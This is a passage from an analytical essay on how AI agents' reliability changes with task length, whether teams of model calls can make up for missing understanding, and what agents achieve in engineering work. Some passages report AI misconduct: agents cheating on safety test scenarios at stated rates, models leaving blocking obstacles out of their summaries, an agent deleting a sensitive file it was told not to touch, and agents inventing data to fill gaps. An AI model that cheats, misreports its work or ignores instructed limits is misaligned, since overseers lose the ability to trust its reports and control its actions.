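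The largest study is *Beyond pass@1* by Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026). They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the plain scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks over two hours.

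Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but they assume that tasks in the third group are only about four times as long as those in the first. In human time, going from 5 minutes to 30 is already a factor of six, and most pairs of tasks are further apart. Qwen3 30B, one of their two examples, succeeded at 75.8% of the short tasks and 22% of those in the third group. If errors were independent, its success rate in the third group would be 33% for tasks four times as long and 19% for tasks six times as long. Measured in human time, then, reliability falls more slowly than independent errors would predict, as it did in METR's data.

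The kind of work affected agents' scores more than its length did. On a score that gives partial credit, software work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Khanal and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o handled retail customers' requests. It succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and on 25% of tasks it succeeded in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have done so on only 2% of tasks, so here too some tasks were reliably easy for the model and others were not.

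*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) uses a much more artificial design, with nine models and 10,664 runs. Six of the models were open, and the other three were small or old commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The models did four kinds of task: keeping a set of account balances up to date, following a variable through a series of changes, applying a list of edits to a short string, and following a hidden chain by using a tool at each link to discover the next. A formula of the form (1 − e)^T described the decline in reliability better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

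The simple law probably works better here than elsewhere because the steps are all alike, no task is much easier than another of the same length, and a wrong balance usually stays wrong. Even so, success on the hidden chain fell much more sharply than the law predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four links, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at sixteen. Squaring the eight-link rate gives a prediction of 76% at sixteen. The published rates for this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per figure, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

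One of Mittal's headline results should be disregarded. The paper reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects from it a 42% success rate on eight-step benchmarks, but the paper's own formula gives 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. The projections for longer tasks have the same problem.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by adding subtasks and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their plots compare GPT-5-mini with Claude Sonnet 4. In each setting, success rates held steady or fell gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply past a certain length. The sharp drop came very early on websites and considerably later in databases and operating systems.

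Some of this decline comes from how Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks. One of their two methods, which they recommend for websites and robots, joins several independent tasks into one. An agent that succeeds at 70% of single tasks will then complete four in a row only 24% of the time, even if it does no worse on the fourth than on the first. METR excludes tasks of this kind. Wang and colleagues also infer that larger models alone are unlikely to fix failures on long tasks. Their evidence cannot support this, because they compared only two models, both from the same year and neither the largest in its family.

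### Errors that persist and errors that agents repair

The formula (1 − e)^T assumes that every error is fatal. In practice an agent may run a test, see it fail and fix the fault. If it repairs a share r of its errors in time, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^T

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and never fixes any, it completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. If it catches and fixes 95% of its errors, it succeeds 78% of the time, and if it fixes 99%, its success rate rises to 95%. An agent can therefore complete a long task despite making several mistakes, and improving its ability to recover raises its success rate, just as reducing its errors would.

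Errors do the most damage when later work builds on them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that creates an intermediate database table and fails to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses the table, and each looks correct on its own. In another example, an agent is told not to touch sensitive system files but later writes a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in its input. The researchers had a language model sort the failed runs by cause, after checking its labels against a human's on 40 runs. Planning mistakes, forgotten constraints and memory limits accounted for a substantial share of the failures.

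In Mittal's runs, the accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. Accuracy could fall this way even if the agents were no more careless late in the task, because an early mistake, such as a wrong account balance, makes later answers that depend on it wrong too. When Mittal gave the models a shortened record of their earlier work, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Losing part of the record seems to have hurt the models more than the shorter input helped them.

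Keeping notes did not help either, at least for the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested. When a scaffold let the models keep a scratchpad and showed them its contents at every turn, six did worse on long tasks and four did about the same. They also found that the strongest models were the most likely to become disorganised in their choice of tools, apparently because they attempted more ambitious plans. This happened in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs.

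Khanal and colleagues also found that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air did not complete even the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They read this as a sign that errors persist, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that long tasks tend to be harder from the first step. If so, accumulating errors would not explain the whole decline, and better error correction would remove only part of it.

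Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that agents have also become better at recovering from errors since 2023. None of the three studies shows how well the best agents of late 2026 repair their errors, but an agent probably has to repair many to finish connected 27-hour tasks half the time.

### People fail on long tasks too

All these figures measure agents against a fixed standard, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people do not meet it either. By the same method, METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes, and the fitted curve puts the testers' success rate on 16-hour tasks at only 22%. On this comparison, GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

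For Claude Opus 4.5, the two curves do not cross until 444 billion minutes. The post warns against taking that figure literally. It means that the model matched or beat the testers at every task length anyone could test. However, the result depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. If better-motivated engineers would succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, the crossing point falls to 36 minutes. METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to persist, so the comparison does not establish that agents have reached human reliability.

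The objection still removes one argument against agents. People's success rates also decline as tasks get longer, so such a decline cannot by itself show that language models lack something essential. People's rates decline more gently, which could reflect a real advantage in correcting mistakes. Ord points out that the gentler decline could also result from pooling testers of different ability, just as pooling easy and hard tasks flattens an agent's curve.

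An employer choosing between an agent and a contractor should compare their reliability directly. But a project that needs fifty correct results in a row has to meet that standard whether agents or people do the work. People make mistakes, so organisations meet it by reviewing, testing and repeating work. The same methods can help agents only if someone can tell when the agents have failed.

### Failures that go unnoticed

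A simple success rate counts all failures equally, even though some do much more harm than others. If an agent reports that it could not open a data file, someone can supply the file and start again. But if the agent invents plausible data to fill the gap, months of work may be wasted.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on tasks, which is one kind of hidden failure. Across 25 scenarios in early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. At these rates, the chance of no cheating across fifty delegated tasks would be 67% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 12% with Fable 5.2. Rates in ordinary work could be quite different, since Gray Swan chose the scenarios as safety tests. The differences between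 models are less easily explained by the choice of scenarios, and they show that a language model can achieve a low rate.

An agent that rarely cheats may still leave problems out of its report. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that developers can correct the problem. Until they do, a manager who reads only the agent's summary may not know which results to distrust.

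### How much reliability a task needs

An agent with a low success rate can be useful when attempts are cheap and anyone can check the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent that is right 10% of the time needs 44 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success. That is acceptable if an attempt costs a few dollars and a program can identify a correct answer.

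Failures are again not independent, which limits how much repeated attempts help. If GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has even odds on each attempt at the rest, seven attempts solve 99% of that last group but only about 66% of all the tasks. Further attempts can't raise the total above two thirds. The check used to accept results also has to be very accurate when the agent is rarely right. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and the check wrongly passes 5% of bad results, about five out of six accepted results will be wrong.

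Other work can't be retried or checked quickly. Suppose an agent chooses the doses for a six-month toxicity study in animals. A poor choice may show up only as an ambiguous result half a year later, and no company would run twenty versions of the study to see which one looks best. If a project contains fifty decisions like this and a single bad one makes it fail, each decision has to be right 98.6% of the time for the project to have a 50% chance of success, and 99.8% of the time for a 90% chance. Nobody has measured a horizon at these levels of reliability, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 range from seconds to a few minutes.

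Most long projects fall between these extremes, because they contain some points where people can check whether the work so far is sound. The length that matters is then the amount of work between trustworthy checks. Suppose an agent takes on a thousand hours of engineering work and gets each hour's work right 80% of the time. If there were a dependable test after every hour and the agent's attempts were independent, it would need an average of 1.25 attempts per hour of work, and would finish. Without the tests, its chance of completing the work with no errors would be 0.8 to the thousandth power, or practically zero. In reality, it would also meet some stretches it could never do, but the tests would show where it was stuck, and a person or a different model could take over.

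## What organising many model calls adds

Agents that work together can provide some of the checks a long project needs, because one agent can test what another has made. They can also split a project into pieces, attempt the hard pieces several times and pool what they find. All of this is consistent with Premise 2, which is only the claim that organising many calls cannot supply an understanding that no individual call has.

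### From hand-built bureaucracies to trained agents

When Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, language models did little more than continue the text they were given. He expected programmers to get useful work out of them by writing programs, which he called bureaucracies, that chained many calls together. In his example, a user asks an assistant to buy a USB stick. A large bureaucracy receives the request and passes it to a small one with the "smart buyer" skill, which searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and buys the stick. In his story, bureaucracies do some impressive things by 2024 but still can't do most tasks reliably, because the calls leave notes for one another and gradually drift off topic. Developers then make progress by training whole bureaucracies with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored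 well.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how the essay had held up. Kokotajlo now equates the notes with chain of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and the bureaucracies with agent frameworks, in which one agent calls another and a further agent reviews the work. He had wrongly expected developers to train models on games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy. They instead used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

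Models therefore now do part of the work that the hand-built bureaucracy used to do. In 2021 a programmer would have needed separate calls to plan, take notes, look things up and try again, whereas an agent now does all of this in one loop because its training rewarded it for doing so. This gives premise 2 some support, since much of the gain in reliability seems to have come from better models rather than from better ways of arranging old ones. It also makes the premise harder to test, because if developers train a system of calls as a whole, it is hard to tell how much of its skill comes from the way the calls are organised and how much from the training.

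### Splitting the work

The simplest way to organise agents is to divide a task among them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation. The nine models were all from 2025 or a little earlier, and the strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had about the same total number of steps as the single agent, so it could not do better just by doing more work. The table gives average success rates.

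| Task set | One agent | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations, and a manager then combines their reports. Splitting up a crafting task works badly. A single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. One team of agents assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate members, although every member could already see the inventory. They used much of their budget on messages,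 which left fewer steps for the work.

Across all the task sets, using a team had an average effect close to zero (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but their results only loosely support this threshold. The best teams gained slightly on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and little on web research and command-line tasks, where it succeeded about a third of the time. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more than how often a single agent succeeds. Fixing a toxic compound without ruining its absorption, for example, is hard to divide, which makes it much more like crafting than financial analysis.

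### Larger teams with larger budgets

Teams of agents usually do better than a single agent when they can spend more. A company that wants a cure may not care whether the team would also win at equal cost. *AgentRadio* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a lead agent with parallel helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, and that much of the gain came from the extra text the helpers could process.

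In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested teams with a manager on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. Each task gives an agent a finished program and its documentation. The agent can run the program but can't see its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the two. The manager divided each task among four or five workers on average, and each worker saw only its own part. When every member ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than the GPT-6 series, teams scored higher than a lone agent but cost three to seven times as much. The lone agent made only about 20 tool calls per task, against 44 to 140 for a team, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work. The researchers couldn't determine this from the experiment because they never gave the lone agent the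 team's budget.

Samway and colleagues kept Sol as the manager but replaced its workers with Luna, a weaker and much cheaper model. When the Luna workers only explored the original program and reported what it did, the team achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol working alone. The weaker workers could collect facts for the manager but could not take over work that needed its ability, which is roughly what premise 2 predicts.

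Managers also limit how far a team can grow. Adding programmers beyond four helped little, because it split the program into more files for the manager to join. Some managers that kept working alongside their teams acted on partial results or finished before every worker had reported. This lowered scores by about 6 points, and telling managers to collect all the reports first removed the loss.

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents work together without a manager. Each agent reads a shared record of what the others have learned, announces which piece it will take, does the work, tests it and merges it into the common program. The record includes failed approaches so that other agents don't repeat them. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and each team had six hours for each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. The average share of hidden tests passed rose from 19.3% with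 one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one task, a document converter called pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

These results contradict any general rule that coordination problems make large teams of agents fail. However, Zhan and colleagues gave teams of every size the same amount of time, so larger teams used more computing. In six hours, 128 agents do 768 hours of work, and nobody ran a single agent for 32 days to compare. The returns also diminished as teams grew. On pandoc, the last eightfold increase in team size added only about four points. Even with 128 agents, the new programs failed 71% of the tests on average.

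Two other studies give some idea of the waste. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent had to process the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. *AgentWorld* (2026), which mostly tested small models on cooperative tasks, found that even with the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. Neither result sets a limit on what a team of agents could do with enough money.

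### Repetition and voting

An organisation can also give several agents the same step and take the majority answer. Suppose each agent gets a step right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three agents each get a step right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets it right 99.97% of the time. When any error ruins the task, one agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while three agents voting on each step complete it 97% of the time.

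Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models, when they had to write out the whole solution, nearly always failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a single move to make. The call received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

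1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99% and the system requires a lead of three votes, it makes an error about once in 970,000 moves, which gives it a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With a lead of four, the chance is 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, which made errors on the order of one move in a thousand. With a lead of three, the system solved the puzzle without error.

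So an unreliable model can carry out more than a million dependent steps. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and they say their result is about execution, not insight. They also acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. The steps were all alike, and each had one correct answer, so a program could count votes by looking for identical answers. If five agents each propose a different change to a toxic compound, there may be no majority. The team's early experiments with agents that divide up problems themselves have gone no further than multiplying large numbers.

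Voting also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a model always gets one kind of step in a hundred wrong and the rest right. It is right 99% of the time, but three copies fail on the same steps, so a vote among them gets all 100 randomly drawn steps right 37% of the time, the same as one copy. If half the errors are shared in this way and half are random, three votes raise the success rate to 60%, and no number of votes can raise it above 61%. When a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, a vote of three lowers its accuracy to 35%.

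Even on the puzzle, the model sometimes got the same move wrong more than once. In a preliminary check, Meyerson and colleagues ran a sample of 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Long, rambling answers were much more likely to be wrong, so the system discarded any answer that exceeded a set length or broke the required format, which reduced the repeated errors. The researchers suggest rewording the question or using different models to reduce them further.

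Rewording will not help if the model has learned something false. If a widely cited paper wrongly reports that a compound is harmless to the liver, every copy of a model that learned from the paper may repeat the mistake, and a different company's model has probably learned from it too. Repeated runs also often share failures in ordinary agent work, as METR's data showed.

### Separate checkers

A checker can catch a shared error if checking the work is easier than doing it. While Zhan and colleagues' agents were rebuilding the PHP programming language, several of them approved a contribution before another agent found a case in which it gave the wrong result. The others withdrew their approval, its author fixed the fault, and the team reviewed the contribution again before merging it. A majority vote would have accepted the faulty code, but because the agents could run it, one counterexample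 was enough to show that it was wrong.

In Samway and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of adding checkers levelled off beyond four, because the additional ones discovered little about the program that the others had not.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports having someone check a team's work, but not the idea that checking is four times as good as leaving it out. They report 17.2-fold error growth in teams whose members worked separately, and 4.4-fold growth in teams with a manager who checked results. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. By the number of tasks failed, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. The separate agents were also at a disadvantage by design, because the system joined their answers together without a vote or a comparison. After the researchers accounted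 for other features of the teams, error growth no longer had a detectable effect on success.

### Whether organisation can create understanding

To illustrate the argument for premise 2, suppose a compound is toxic because a liver enzyme turns it into a reactive product, and the model can't work this out from any input a scaffold could give it. A manager agent running this model won't assign any worker to investigate the enzyme. The workers won't propose the explanation, and if one stumbles on it, the checkers won't see why it is better than the alternatives. Adding a thousand copies of the same model lets the organisation do more work, but none of the copies will understand the problem.

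Human institutions do things that no member could do alone, but they rely on members who understand the parts. Meyerson and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which by one estimate depends on the contributions of about a billion people, none of whom could make it from raw materials. No one needs to understand the whole phone, but somebody at the chip company does understand chips. People in a firm also differ in training and learn from years of work, while copies of one model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

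Copies can still know different things if they read different material. In the search for a kidney drug, the workers collectively read far more than would fit in the input of a single call, and a manager can compare summaries that no worker has seen together. This adds knowledge, but the manager must be able to recognise any useful connection between the summaries.

Taken literally, premise 2 is false. A neural network's calculations consist of simple operations such as multiplying and adding, so enough clerks who could do only arithmetic could run the strongest language model by hand, given its numbers and the right instructions. The organisation would then answer questions about biochemistry that none of the clerks understood. Meyerson and colleagues similarly note that every model already breaks down into primitive operations on a chip. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the understanding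 was in the numbers and instructions, which the clerks did not produce. This seems right, and it suggests a more modest premise, that people who do not know how to solve a problem are unlikely to find an arrangement of model calls that makes up for what the model doesn't understand.

Even this version has exceptions, because organisations can search. The immune system finds antibodies against germs it has never encountered by producing a huge variety of cells and multiplying those that bind, without understanding anything. Similarly, a model that rarely produces the right molecule can still find it in thousands of attempts if a reliable test can substitute for understanding. Much of AI's recent success in mathematics relied on checkers of this sort. Search fails if the model never produces the right kind of answer, or if testing enough candidates is impractical.

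Agents can also consult specialised tools. A language model that can't predict how a protein folds can call AlphaFold, and other agents might run simulators of biological systems. Laboratory experiments can serve the same purpose, and may provide information that nobody had before. The agent then has to know which tool to use, what input to give it and when to distrust the result, which is a different and perhaps easier skill than working out the answer itself.

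A software project gives some evidence that what a team of agents can do still depends on the individual model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. Carlini notes that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large sets of tests. In this case, a team made good use of an ability the newest model had, but had not made up for the lack of it in older models.

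### Telling real solutions from false ones

Search and checking both require an organisation to recognise a good answer. Soares raises this problem for a bureaucracy of human regulators in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. The regulators have to decide which companies may build more capable AI when the companies make competing claims that their systems are safe. He thinks they might manage if several teams had rival theories of how AI systems work and had proved their understanding, for instance by predicting strange failures before anyone observed them. The regulators could then follow the scientists' consensus. He expects them to fail in the present state of the field.

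Soares gives three reasons. First, the honest answer, that nobody knows enough to proceed, is hardly among the options. Second, the people who want to go ahead have money, power and status. Third, a regulator who can't say what knowledge is missing will find it hard to keep refusing everyone. Applying his argument to how a bureaucracy of AIs makes its own decisions takes an extra step. The first reason applies directly, because checkers can't select an explanation that no worker has proposed. The third applies in part, because a model that lacks the relevant theory has no good grounds for rejecting a plausible proposal. The second has no obvious counterpart among copies of one model.

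How much extra checkers help depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose agents produce 1,000 explanations for a compound's toxicity, of which one is right, and a checker always passes the right one but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. About 50 wrong explanations survive. A second checker with independent errors reduces the 50 to 2.5 on average, and a third reduces them to about 0.12, so an explanation that passes all three is very probably correct. But if the three checkers are copies of one model and all pass the same 50 wrong explanations, the second and third checks remove none of them. The organisation would then have three favourable reviews of each of the 50 and no way to see that it should distrust them.

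Soares argues that a theory of how to control very capable AI has to work on the first real attempt, because there may be no second one. Medicine is in a better position because a wrong theory about a liver enzyme can fail in a dish of cells, where little is lost and researchers can learn from the failure. Such an experiment's errors are also largely independent of the model's errors, so it can expose a mistake that every copy of the model shares, as long as some agent proposes the experiment and the cells behave enough like a patient's liver.

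### Where premise 2 holds

Organisation can therefore make up for a lack of understanding more in some parts of drug research than in others. Premise 2 is no obstacle to the search for a kidney drug if the answer is already in published papers. It is also weak when agents have to find a molecule that blocks a known protein, provided a laboratory can accurately test thousands of candidates and the model occasionally proposes a good one.

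The limits of adding more model calls are clearest when agents must choose which protein to target in a disease that no animal or cell model reproduces well. Agents can propose many targets and vote on them, but copies of the same language model may all favour the same wrong one, and the only test that would correct them is a trial in patients that takes years. More calls can't solve this problem. Solving it requires a language model that chooses better before the evidence arrives, or a faster experiment that people have good reason to trust.

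## Engineering work done by agents

Premise 3 includes the claim that current language models cannot do difficult engineering unaided. This claim is easier to test than the one about biochemistry, because companies already give agents a lot of engineering work.

### What makes engineering difficult

Engineering means making something that has to work, such as a program, a pump or a process for producing a drug. Four things can make it difficult. The requirements may be unclear, so the engineer has to find out what people need before building anything. A change to one part may break another. Tests may be slow or costly. And someone has to take responsibility for the whole, which means noticing problems nobody was asked to look for, deciding when it is ready to use and answering for it if it fails.

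| | Software | Hardware, such as a chip or a pump | Laboratory work, such as making a drug in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Exact for a copy of an existing program, often vague for a new product | Usually detailed, with aims that conflict, such as speed and heat | Clear about the product, often unclear about which conditions matter |
| Interacting parts | Sometimes millions of lines, all open to inspection | Parts also affect one another through heat, vibration and wear | Materials vary between batches, and many reactions are hard to observe |
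| Time for one test | Seconds to hours | Hours in simulation, weeks or months for a prototype | Days to months |
| Cost of a late mistake | Often a quick repair, sometimes a serious failure | A new prototype or a recall | A lost batch or harm to patients |

There are exceptions to these typical cases. The software in a radiotherapy machine, for example, takes seconds to run, but an error in it can kill a patient. Almost all the evidence about agents comes from software, and the most impressive results come from software with exact requirements.

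### Rebuilding a finished program

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. The programs include interpreters, compression tools and software for cryptography and biology.

The agent gets an unusually complete specification. It has the documentation and a set of example tests, and it can run the original program on any input and see the output. It can score its own work on the example tests at any time. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code.

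Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a task counts as solved only if the new version produces exactly the same output as the old one on every test. Epoch AI hides about 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of correct answers. It also scores the new version on a separate system that lacks the original program, to stop an agent from passing by secretly calling it. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

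The best-known result is for gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They failed a test of a rarely used command for handling dates, so even these versions fall just short of Epoch AI's definition of a solution.

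Agents also rebuilt programs other than gotree. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored above 99%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rebuilt gotree, and both models did so in several programming languages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the solve rate of Opus 4.7, the leading model that June, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model still failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600 and had no human involvement.

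At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, or 3 to 25 times the 27-hour horizon METR reported in November for newer models. The two results are compatible, because a time horizon averages over many tasks and gotree is a single task that suited the agent well. Epoch AI also estimated the human time rather than measuring it. Most importantly, the agent could compare its work with the original after every change, so it only had to get from one test to the next.

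Memorisation may also have helped. Most of the 25 programs are open source, so the models probably saw their code during training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs for which it found none, and failed on some for which it found them. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed.

An agent that has a finished program can also settle nearly every question about requirements by running it. If the documentation doesn't say what gotree should do with a branch that has no name, the agent can run gotree on such a tree and see. An engineer who designs a new product has to ask somebody or decide. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies AI developers with training data, notes that an agent editing a mature program similarly inherits earlier engineers' decisions about how to handle time zones,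 duplicate entries and errors. Mercor therefore has models build copies of products from an empty workspace, with only a written specification. Even that is easier than designing something new, because the person who writes the specification can look at a product that already works.

MirrorCode shows that agents can build large programs with many interacting parts. Its tasks have clear requirements and fast tests by design, and nobody has to depend on the finished programs.

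### Two factoring records

In September 2026, two engineers used agents to break the record for factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a certain number. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as factoring very large numbers is impractical. The previous record, set in 2020, was for an 829-bit number from a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published in 1991.

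Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September. Reports such as kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credit AI agents and GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Before those reports, Lu said he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American guessed that he had tried primes at random until one worked. That guess can't be right, because there are more than 10^120 primes of the relevant length.

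*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude and idle GPUs to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 on 19 September. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

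This was useful engineering, and Claude had no finished GPU program of this kind to copy. But the existing software showed how to do the calculation, and the requirements fit into one sentence. An engineer could check a new version against the existing software by factoring a small number with both, and anyone can check the final answer by multiplying the two primes.

The records are weaker evidence of what agents can do unaided, because people chose the problem and supplied the machines. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes and credits Claude, but does not explain who made the technical decisions. If Weis spent the ten days correcting Claude's mistakes, the result would show that an expert with an agent can do more than an expert without one. If he typed a single instruction and waited, it would be strong evidence against premise 3.

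### Redesigning and modernising software

Rewriting a system that works badly is closer to ordinary engineering, because copying its behaviour would also copy its faults. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) uses a real case. Proof, a collaborative document editor, crashed repeatedly after launch and left users unable to open important work. Small repairs were not enough, and someone had to rethink its structure.

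The company Every gave senior engineers and several models the same frozen copy of a codebase. The engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 when it carried out a plan written by Opus 4.7, which suggests that Opus 4.7 lost many of its points in execution rather than planning.

On this evidence, a June 2026 model could match a senior engineer at redesigning a system of moderate size without a correct version to imitate. But the evidence covers only one system, and Every designed the benchmark itself. Users had already discovered what was wrong, so the agent did not have to notice that Proof was failing. It also did not have to decide that Proof needed a rewrite or move live documents to the new version without losing any.

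Hong found less favourably that even newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Both this and the more favourable result could easily be right. The tests behind the more favourable result each set one clearly defined problem, while a research group's daily tasks depend on knowing what colleagues want and which details matter to them.

Agents have also updated software that biologists use. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, some of which now run more than 60 times faster. In one, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex moved MHCflurry, which predicts the targets that immune cells will recognise, to a different machine-learning library. They took turns as developer and reviewer, and the work involved about 10,000 lines of code. In every project, the agents could compare their work with a finished program, but according to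 the article they could not judge whether the science in the software was right.

### From written code to finished products

Companies are releasing more software now that agents do so much of the programming, but releases have so far grown less than the amount of code.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The pull requests also got larger, so the developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

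To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The full effect could be as high as 2.09 times if AI also caused the company-wide rise, for instance because better models reached everyone at once. It could also be lower, since developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero.

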